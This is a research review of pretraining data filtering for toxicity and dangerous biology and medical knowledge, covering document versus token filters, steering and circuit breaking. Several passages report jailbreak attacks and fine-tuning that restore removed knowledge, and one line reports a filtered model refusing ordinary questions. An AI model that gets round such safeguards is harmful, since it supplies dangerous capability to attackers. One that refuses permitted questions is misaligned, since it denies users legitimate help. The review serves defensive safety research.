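Removing toxic text also affects abilities that a developer wants to keep. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each to study the effects of choices about pretraining data. For the toxicity experiments, they used the Perspective API to filter a version of C4 made without the word list, and the Pile, which combines web pages with books, scientific papers, computer code and other sources. They removed documents that scored above a threshold, which they set at 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

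The researchers measured toxic output by having the models continue prompts. They measured how well each model recognised toxic text by fine-tuning it on labelled toxic and harmless examples and testing it on new ones. They also fine-tuned the models for question answering and tested them on up to 30 datasets. The table shows the changes for C4 relative to a model trained on all the data.

| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
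|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

As filters got stricter, models produced steadily less toxic text but also got worse at recognizing it. The recognition score is the chance that a model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. With the strictest filter, the score fell only from 91.1% to 90.2% on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, but from 84.2% to 75.6% on the final round of DynaHate, a collection of hateful messages designed to be hard for classifiers. Fine-tuning may teach a model to recognize common forms of abuse but not the less familiar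 ones it would have seen in the removed pages.

The word list removed 21% of this version of C4 and reduced toxic output by 25.6%. The Perspective API filter with a threshold of 0.7 removed only 14% and reduced toxic output by nearly the same amount. Both filters weakened the model's ability to recognize toxic text about equally.

The decline in question answering is harder to interpret because, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, the filtered models also had less varied data. But a model trained on C4 without its least toxic 8% answered questions better than one trained on all of it, so the amount of data cannot fully explain the decline. Toxic documents were longer than average and scored higher on a quality classifier. In the Pile, this is probably due in part to books, which contain careful prose along with swearing and sex.

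Filtering C4 for quality improved most of the question-answering results but raised toxic output by 7% to 11%, depending on the threshold. A developer who filters for both quality and toxicity may therefore lose some of the benefit of each.

Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Results also varied between datasets. On the Pile, a threshold of 0.3 removed about as much data as it did on C4 but reduced toxic output by only 31%. They concluded that developers should use pretraining to build a model's ability to recognise toxicity, and reduce toxic output afterwards by other means.

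### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took this advice further. They suspected that pretraining a model on more toxic text would make it easier to detoxify afterward. To test this, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 (about 20 billion tokens) plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

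Their argument starts from the way models represent concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal activations. Because a model has to represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

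Each v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of its concept. An entanglement of 0 means the concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it is the same as or opposite to another. If the directions for toxicity and frank medical language overlap by 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from frank medical language. A developer could suppress toxicity with less damage to other abilities if its direction were more distinct.

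The researchers first tried this in a very small model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. The lowest possible entanglement was 0.43. Patterns that were rare in the training data started out more entangled than the others, but as the researchers added examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the common patterns' average of about 0.8.

The evidence for Olmo-1B is more indirect. It comes from simple linear classifiers trained to tell toxic from harmless statements using the activations of each attention head, a component that combines information from different tokens. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained without any, and more heads reached high accuracy. Toxicity was therefore easier to read from the activations, but this does not directly show that it overlapped less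 with other concepts.

They then steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity during text generation. The Perspective API scored the output from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text. They used loss on ordinary web text to measure damage to general ability.

| Training data and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
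| C4 only, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model with medium steering, and had a lower loss. The advantage was less clear at higher strengths. The 4chan model with medium steering and the C4 model with strong steering had similar losses, but the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen prompts and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The lowest toxicity scores came with a loss of 3.23, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 25, compared with 13.5 for the unsteered C4 model.

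Training data with about 10% 4chan text worked best. With more than that, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. The benefit also depended on the detoxification method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the ToxiGen score to 38.9 for the C4 model and 27.5 for the 10% model. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the two models scored almost the same, at 39.3 and 37.6.

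Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using software that searches for text that gets round a model's defences. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 10% model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about lost capability, because all the models scored between 31% and 33% on MMLU, not far above random guessing.

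These results are most useful to a company that keeps its weights private. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn off the steering, and would have a more toxic model than if the developer had left out the 4chan posts. The benefit may not extend to other subjects either. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that models trained without medical text could still learn to refuse medical questions.

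### Is knowledge easier to filter than propensity?

O'Brien and colleagues had far more success with biology. Their filters removed less than a tenth of the documents, and models trained on the rest scored close to chance on cloze questions about dangerous biology. This fits their hypothesis that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for behavioral tendencies.

An invented example shows why this is plausible. Suppose that, in a collection of 400 million pages, 200 contain a laboratory protocol and 20 million have a contemptuous tone. A filter that catches 98% of each leaves four copies of the protocol and 400,000 contemptuous pages. A model may not learn the protocol reliably from four copies, but 400,000 pages are plenty for it to learn contempt.

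Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues both reduced toxic output by filtering, which rules out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that filtering cannot change a propensity at all. But they had to remove much more text for a smaller effect. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, removing 5% of C4 lowered toxic output by 9%, and removing 14% lowered it by about 24%.

The results of Li and colleagues fit the hypothesis even better. Their cleanest model was trained only on C4, from which the word list had already removed the most obvious abuse. Yet it scored 41.4 on ToxiGen, not far below the 49.5 of the model trained with 4chan data. Some of this toxicity may come from the prompts, because a base model tends to continue in the style of its prompt, whatever the filter removed from its training data.

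Toxicity is partly a propensity, but it also depends on knowledge. Understanding a coded slur takes specific knowledge, which may be why strict filtering hurt recognition so much on DynaHate. A filter might therefore remove rare slurs from a model's vocabulary while leaving its tendency to be insulting mostly unchanged.

Differences between the studies could also explain the gap. The Perspective API was trained on online comments, not web pages, whereas the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues targeted the test's vocabulary. The toxicity test was also stricter. A model fails the test of Welbl and colleagues if one continuation in 25 is toxic, while it must answer many questions correctly to pass a biology test. A toxicity filter of the same quality might look just as successful if it were judged by an equally lenient test.

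Two kinds of results would be evidence against the hypothesis. The first is if filtering out a few per cent of the data almost eliminated a widespread propensity, even with prompts unlike the removed text. The second is if a model worked out precise protocols from general science after an accurate filter had removed every description of them.

A more controlled experiment would plant a fact and a habit in the same training data. Researchers could add the boiling point of veltrine to 1,000 documents and a habit of insulting port inspectors to 1,000 others, then train models with and without a filter that catches 98% of each. If the fact disappeared and the habit survived, that would strongly support the hypothesis. If both disappeared, the number of documents would matter more than the difference between knowledge and propensity. Filtering should then work on rare habits too, and fail on dangerous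 facts that are common on the web.

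## How much useful capability is lost when dangerous knowledge is removed?

Filtering out dangerous knowledge has reduced useful capability only slightly on the tests that researchers usually run. In the two main experiments, by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, filtered models lost between a third and all of their above-chance score on dangerous subjects, while their scores in unrelated subjects hardly changed. The clearest losses of useful knowledge were in harmless biology, chemistry and medicine, which the usual tests cover thinly. Both teams used models much weaker than current ones, and these results are from before anyone fine-tuned the models to restore the dangerous knowledge.

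### How the Deep Ignorance models scored

A fair comparison requires the same amount of training for each model, because a model trained on less text usually learns less about everything. Filtering left O'Brien and colleagues with less text, so they repeated some of it to train their filtered models on the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered one. The blocklist removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. If those were of average length, about 458 billion of the original 500 billion tokens would remain, and 42 billion of them would be used twice. That much repetition should do little harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) cites earlier work in which returns diminished only after about four passes through the same data.

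The team tried the blocklist alone and the blocklist followed by the ModernBERT classifier, in both pretraining and midtraining. The multiple-choice column covers the 868 questions left after the team removed the guessable ones.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
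| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier ("weak") | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The cloze results are the most convincing. All four filtered models scored about what random guessing would produce, while the unfiltered model scored 11 points above chance. With the answer options shown, the filtered models still beat chance by 9 to 12 points. They may have kept some knowledge or used clues that the team's screening missed. Such clues clearly helped on the 405 discarded questions, where the weak-filter model scored 57% and the strong-filter model 49%. On the full set of 1,273 questions, the two models scored 41% and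 40%, which overstates their knowledge.

A filtered model could also score badly because the filter removed the exam questions from which models learn the multiple-choice format. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the blocklist caught. Both models improved by about two points on dangerous biology, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

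The weak filter lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points and the strong filter by 1.7. The unfiltered model scored only 19.9 points above chance, so the strong filter's 1.7-point drop was about 9% of that margin. The choice of midtraining filter may have mattered more than the choice of pretraining filter, since both models with only a blocklist in midtraining scored 43.2%. Midtraining supplied one token in eleven, but scientific papers made up 23% of it. There was only one model for each combination of filters, so differences of about a point could be random variation. Repeating the runs would have been expensive, as the project's pretraining contract came to $476,000.

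With the weak filter, the average over the four general tests rose by 1.8 points. Nearly all of this gain came from LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. In a second set of results in the same paper, the unfiltered model scored 51.9% on LAMBADA instead of 47.1%, which shrank the average gain to half a point. The results are therefore weak evidence that filtering improves a model's general ability.

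O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing almost a tenth of the data reduced the model's useful capability so little, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

A developer could instead try to suppress dangerous knowledge after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, which earlier work had found to be the best such method. It trains a small set of additional weights to keep the model's internal activations unchanged on harmless text and to turn them perpendicular to their original direction on dangerous text, which scrambles the model's processing of the subject. A second version added latent adversarial training, in which an optimiser alters the activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge and the model learns to withstand this.

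Filtering and circuit breaking had similarly small effects on general ability. Circuit breaking produced slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and filtering produced slightly lower scores on the cloze questions.

The team also attacked the models through their prompts. Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when the prompt contained 16 example questions with correct answers, but filtering worked better on average against a string of characters that software had optimised to draw out correct answers. Models with both defences resisted the 16-example attack better than models with filtering alone.

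These results give little reason to prefer filtering to circuit breaking if a company keeps its weights private. The case for filtering depends mainly on how the two compare when an attacker can change the weights.

### Anthropic's matched pairs

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a classifier had first removed weapons-related text from the training data. They kept the number of training examples equal by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool of documents. This avoids repeating documents, but it requires spare text, which a developer that already trains on all its good documents doesn't have.

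They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP questions and reported each result relative to the unfiltered model:

score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance)

A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. At the threshold the team selected, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so

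score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter therefore removed a third of the above-chance score, which is the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. The total score fell by 2.9 percentage points. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. Under that assumption, k was about 12% for the unfiltered model and about 8% for the filtered one, so the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to lose.

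Dividing by such a small margin also makes the result less certain. Chen and colleagues give an error of ±0.4 points on each accuracy. If this is a standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 22% to 44%.

The same formula gives *Deep Ignorance*'s weak filter a score of 0.50 on multiple-choice questions and 0.16 on cloze questions, so it removed more. But its blocklist came from the same kind of papers as the test questions, and the two teams used different models and question sets.

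For prose and computer code, Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower for better models, and turned it around so that higher scores would again be better:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

If filtering raised perplexity from 10 to 10.3, the score would be 0.97. This is not directly comparable to a score of 0.97 on exam questions. A model scores 0 on exam questions when it knows nothing, but it scores 0 on prose when its perplexity has doubled, even though it still knows a great deal. Small losses on prose and code may therefore be more serious than they look.

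### How to read a safety-capability curve

A single result shows only one possible compromise, so Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison at a range of thresholds. In an invented example, an unfiltered model correctly answers 45% of questions about veltrine and 65% of questions about ordinary chemistry. Its developer then trains three more models, lowering the threshold each time.

| Threshold | Veltrine accuracy | Veltrine score | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry score |
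|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45% | 1.00 | 65% | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.75 | 65% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.50 | 63% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.25 | 53% | 0.70 |

The trade-off can be plotted with usefulness (here chemistry) on the horizontal axis and danger (veltrine) on the vertical axis. The unfiltered model sits at (1, 1), and the ideal is (1, 0), with all the chemistry and none of the veltrine. A method that made the model equally worse at both subjects would move it down the diagonal towards (0, 0). A good filter first moves the model almost straight down, because it removes the most obviously dangerous pages first. The path then bends to the left as the filter starts to remove ordinary chemistry. In the example, each step lowers the veltrine score by 0.25, but the loss in chemistry rises from nothing to 0.05 and then to 0.25. Most developers would stop at a veltrine score of 0.5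 or earlier. The better of two filters is the one that leaves less danger at the same level of usefulness.

In Anthropic's experiments, overly aggressive filters mainly lowered scores on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, as one would expect, so the team used those questions to choose between filters. With the chosen filter at the selected threshold of 0.939, scores did not drop significantly on any test of harmless capabilities, including prose, code, MMLU as a whole, and chemistry and biology.

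The effect on mathematics was less clear, because filtering lowered the score at some thresholds and raised it at others. There is no obvious reason why filtering out weapons text would improve a model's mathematics, so much of this variation is probably noise. Chen and colleagues do not explain it, but if they applied their formula to mathematics too, it likely magnified small random changes. If a model of this size scored only two points above the baseline, a random change of one point would move its relative score by 0.5.

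Noise also makes some thresholds look better than they are, so a developer who picks the best-looking one will tend to overstate the filter's benefit. Training a second pair of models at the chosen threshold would give a fairer estimate.

### Damage to neighbouring sciences

Filters can reduce a model's knowledge of nearby subjects in two ways. They remove harmless documents by mistake, and they remove dangerous documents that also contain harmless information the model would have learned. A better classifier solves only the first problem.

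The second problem appears in a small experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with all of biology as the subject to remove. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed only the articles Wikipedia's classifier labelled as biology. A strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

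On culture, geography and history, both filtered models had a lower loss than the unfiltered one, because they spent more of their training on those subjects. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the weak filter raised the loss, even though it had removed no articles with those labels. Biology articles had evidently helped the unfiltered model learn these neighbouring subjects. The strict filter raised the loss on them further, because it also removed the articles with those labels. A real safety filter targets a much narrower subject than biology, so its side effects should be smaller. The experiment measured only loss, which does not show how many medical questions a model would get wrong.

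The separation can be much cleaner when dangerous data are easy to label. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on proteins instead of sentences. These models learn to predict hidden amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Biologists use such models to study and design proteins. A database records which organism each protein comes from, so the team could remove viral proteins without judging the meaning of a text.

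Removing the viral data from training changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 at any model size. An equivalence test, which checks whether two results are practically the same, ruled out a change of more than 0.02. This is stronger evidence than the usual finding of "no significant drop", which can mean only that the test was too small to detect one.

The filtered models got worse at tasks that matter for medicine. In one test, models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and were scored on how well the ranking agreed with laboratory measurements, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, removing all viral proteins lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124. Most of the loss was in the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the score fell by 0.342, compared with only 0.018 for the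 influenza family. The filter would therefore hinder someone studying drug resistance in HIV but barely affect someone trying to alter influenza.

### What "no degradation" leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". Their results support this for the weak filter, but the claim covers only the unrelated capabilities they tested.

Besides MMLU and LAMBADA, the team used PIQA, which tests knowledge of everyday physical tasks, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an ordinary situation. A model could lose all its knowledge of virology and still do well on PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. MMLU includes virology and several medical subjects, but it averages them with law, history and philosophy. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a 10-point fall in virology would lower the overall score by less than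 0.2 points.

The team's two narrower MMLU scores, one excluding biology and one covering school and college biology, both leave out virology and medical genetics. These subjects overlap with WMDP and are the most vulnerable to filtering. The paper shows the school and college biology score as bars in a chart, without numbers, and describes the effects on general ability as minor. Some of the overlapping knowledge is dangerous, so a lower virology score would be partly intended. But a public-health adviser needs much of the same knowledge, and neither score would show whether the model had lost it.

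Filtering also can't take away knowledge that a model would never have learned. By the same calculation as before, the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* knew the answers to only about 27% of MMLU questions. The team deliberately stopped training once its model reached 50% on the biology part of WMDP. It scored 53% on the full set of those questions, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size. A weak model may lose nothing when a specialist paper is removed, because it would not have understood the paper, while a stronger model might have learned a useful technique from it.

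*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that language models can do best with no quality filter, depending on the size of the model. It studies low-quality text in settings where data are scarce, so it applies only indirectly to safety filters. But it suggests that small models are a poor guide to how much capability a large model would lose from filtering.

The replacement data also make the loss in capability harder to measure. Many of the documents that replaced those removed by the weak filter were presumably scientific, so the weak-filter result reflects both the removal of dangerous biology and the addition of harmless science. To measure how much the addition helped preserve the MMLU score, a developer could train a model with the same filter but use ordinary web pages as replacements. Comparing the weak filter with the strong one, which did lower MMLU, isn't enough because they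 differ in both the amount removed and the replacement text.

Nearly all of these tests use multiple-choice or cloze questions, which measure whether a model can recognise a fact. A laboratory scientist is more likely to ask why an experiment failed, and a doctor to ask what to do about a patient with three conflicting symptoms. O'Brien and colleagues trained only base models, so they could not test such conversations.

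### Doctors, researchers and defenders

Doctors would have good reason to want a model trained on some of the documents that the filters removed. In random samples of what the weak filter took out of the midtraining data, O'Brien and colleagues found a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells in hepatitis B patients, a report on the rejection of transplanted lungs, and a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics. Blocklisted terms such as "memory B cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies" are common in hospitals. These few samples can't show how much medical writing the filter removed.

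*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for how models refuse biological requests, notes that dangerous biological knowledge has already accelerated beneficial research. Removing it could most hurt the people who defend against biological attacks. Filtering happens before the model has any users, so no threshold can make a piece of knowledge available to a vaccine developer but not to an attacker.

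Developers could restore some of this value for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a closed model to a database of dual-use information that only approved users can access. Their tests suggest this could work, because the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. But those questions required only one short passage, and a real research problem may depend on hundreds of papers.

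Another option is to keep a second model that has the dangerous knowledge and offer it only to people such as medical researchers. A developer could make one by training the filtered model further on the removed documents. But Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn less from documents if it sees them after pretraining rather than during it, so specialists might still get a weaker assistant than one trained on unfiltered data from the start.

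*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes tiers of access to pathogen data, similar to the biosafety levels of laboratories. Legitimate researchers could then train their own models on sensitive data under supervision. Assigning data to tiers requires knowing what a model loses without them, and the paper calls for systematic tests of how including or excluding datasets changes what a model can do.

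## Can a filter remove less than a whole document, and does it work at larger scale?

A filter can remove single words and phrases instead of whole documents. In the main experiment of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 paper by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, this did less damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects than removing whole documents. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened as the models grew. The largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and it is unknown whether the trend continues in far larger ones.

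Rathi and Radford argue for removing less than a whole document because sensitive material is spread thinly. Only about 23% of the documents in their training data, a set of web pages selected for educational content, contained no medical words. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in these were about medicine. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical phrases in the pages it keeps. Models can learn from such phrases. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short French phrases in English pages.

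### How to label single tokens

The researchers used medicine as the forget domain because models of this size know too little about weapons for a test to show anything. Biology was the nearby retain domain. Medicine included symptoms, treatments, drugs and virology, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

A label for a whole document doesn't show which of its words are medical, so the team took labels from the internal activations of another model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used a published sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into a few active features from a large dictionary, in this case one of about 16,000 features. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics. One Claude model described each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After the team discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical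 ones remained.

A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features at least four standard deviations above their average. The software then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, and repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. The rule can therefore label all three words in "insert the catheter".

Running Gemma over the whole training set would have taken more computation than training the largest model on it. The team instead labelled 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, and used them to train a smaller classifier. The classifier uses two language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because the words on both sides show whether "virus" refers to an infection or to malicious software. A linear classifier combines their activations at each token. The full classifier's F1 on web text was 0.89,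 compared with 0.81 for a classifier built on a large version of ModernBERT. If each of the two models has 224 million weights, labelling the whole training set takes about 8% of the computation needed to train the 1.8-billion-weight model, and the share falls as the trained model grows.

### One sentence, two kinds of token filter

Suppose the training data contains the sentence "The cook had malaria, so the doctor gave him quinine and they sailed at dawn", and the classifier flags "malaria" and "gave him quinine". In the table, ■ stands for the hidden-text marker.

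| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | The whole sentence | Every word |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Every word except the flagged ones |
| Token removal | The cook had ■, so the doctor ■ ■ ■ and they sailed at dawn | Every visible word |
| Document filtering | Nothing | Nothing |

With loss masking, the model still receives "malaria" as input when it predicts "the doctor", and that prediction counts towards the loss. It can therefore learn that people call a doctor for malaria. After many such sentences, it may learn roughly what the disease is, even though it rarely produces the name.

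Token removal prevents this, because the model learns only that something hidden came before the doctor. But the gap makes the harmless words around it harder to predict.

### Token filters against document filters

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They measured loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers from unrelated fields. At 521 million weights, they also varied the filter thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given medical loss, the token-filtered model had a lower biology loss than the document-filtered one.

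They then trained the largest models to answer questions. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on scores in other subjects. On open-ended health questions, which another model graded, the token-filtered models gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

The filtered models often gave fluent wrong answers. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal answered that a cold is a lack of heat. A developer who filters out a subject therefore also has to train the model to decline questions about it, or users will get confident wrong answers.

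### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

To express the effect of a filter as one number, the researchers asked how much computation it wastes on the forget domain. They trained a filtered model with an amount of computation C_filtered and measured its loss on medical text. They then estimated C_unfiltered, the computation with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss. The effective compute slowdown is

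slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Because larger models also received more text, computation grew with the square of model size, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model with about 1/84 as many weights. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-weight model with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million weights, and the document-filtered model did about as well as one with 330 million.

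The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. The smallest model in the series, with 61 million weights, took only about 900 times less computation than the largest, so the figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' curve below the sizes tested.

Loss can also overstate how much a model doesn't know. A model that has never had to produce certain words gives them tiny probabilities, and a little training can correct this. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) reports an extreme case, using a notation for molecules in which a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. When the loss on these digits was masked, the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the digits were restored to the loss, the probability was 0.36, which means the loss on them had fallen from 7.8 to 1.0. The botulism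 answers suggest that the medical models lacked more than vocabulary, but lack of practice in producing certain words could explain part of the 7,000-fold slowdown.

### Does filtering keep working in larger models?

Both kinds of filter had a greater effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend for document filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, though they did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works, which they can do from any text. As models grow, more of their improvement comes from knowledge of the subject itself, which a filtered model can't get from the remaining data.

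Marosi and Antal describe this growing gap with a formula. In their main experiment, models learned chess from records of games, and the researchers masked the loss on some of the moves a player made when in check. The formula compares models with the same loss L on all other moves. If f is the fraction of in-check moves that still counted, the odds that a model picks a legal escape are

odds(L, f) = f · odds(L, 1) + (1 − f) · odds(L, 0)

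The last term is what a model learns about escaping check from the rest of the game. Among weak models, the odds that a model trained with masking escaped check were about 13% of those for a fully trained model. Among the strongest, they were about 1.4%, so the deficit from masking grew as the models improved.

The researchers also trained models only on games without a check. When these models saw a check for the first time, they had trouble recognising which moves it ruled out, but they chose among the legal moves almost as well as fully trained models. Among legal replies alone, they ranked the human's move first in 65% to 68% of games, against 68% to 71% for the fully trained models. A filter that removes every description of a dangerous procedure may similarly leave a strong model with most of the skills that the procedure requires.

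General progress also reduced the training needed to add the missing skill later. In the largest test, researchers removed 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a model with 7 billion weights. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When the researchers put the Rust documents back, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

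The slowdown is also a relative measure, whereas danger depends on a model's absolute capability. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and token removal again causes a 7,000-fold slowdown. The model would predict text in the forget domain about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10²² operations. That is more than half the computation used to train the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, which answered questions on dangerous biology well above chance. The slowdown could be larger at that scale, since it grew with scale in the experiments.

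The effect of filtering could also shrink as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful the model finds with a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. The experiments so far give good reason to expect filtering to limit dangerous skills in larger models too, but they don't show that a filtered frontier model would lack the knowledge needed to help an attacker.

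### Wrong labels and strict thresholds

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels before filtering. A small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases reduced its effectiveness more slowly.

Lowering a poor classifier's threshold can make up for its errors by making the filter stricter. A very strict filter removes nearly all the medical text it targets and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters gave a better trade-off between medical and other knowledge as the models grew. Stricter filters also raised the loss on harmless text at every size, so a model would need more training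 to reach the same general ability.

The labels can be fairly crude, since token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents produced only slightly worse filters. A token classifier trained on the output of a much weaker classifier could become more accurate than that weaker classifier, while a document classifier trained in the same way became less accurate than the classifier that supplied its labels. This matters for frontier developers, who may have no stronger model to supply the labels.

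Filtering also has to start early. Masking was about ten times less effective when the researchers began it 40% of the way through training instead of at the start. A developer who filters only the last stage of pretraining would lose most of the benefit.

### Fine-tuning and refusals

The researchers then trained their models further on medical papers, as an attacker with the weights could, until each matched the unfiltered model's loss. They compared these models with one treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

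In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison with their own models of 113 million to 1 billion weights and found a much smaller advantage. Undoing token removal took only 1.3 to 2.2 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering. Their largest model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, and undoing token removal in it took about 230,000. The two teams used different training methods and model sizes, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, the 7,000-fold slowdown is not a reliable estimate of how much more training an attacker would need.

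Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. This was surprising, because Longpre and colleagues had found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising it, which suggested that a model without medical knowledge might also be worse at spotting medical questions. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly, because it refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

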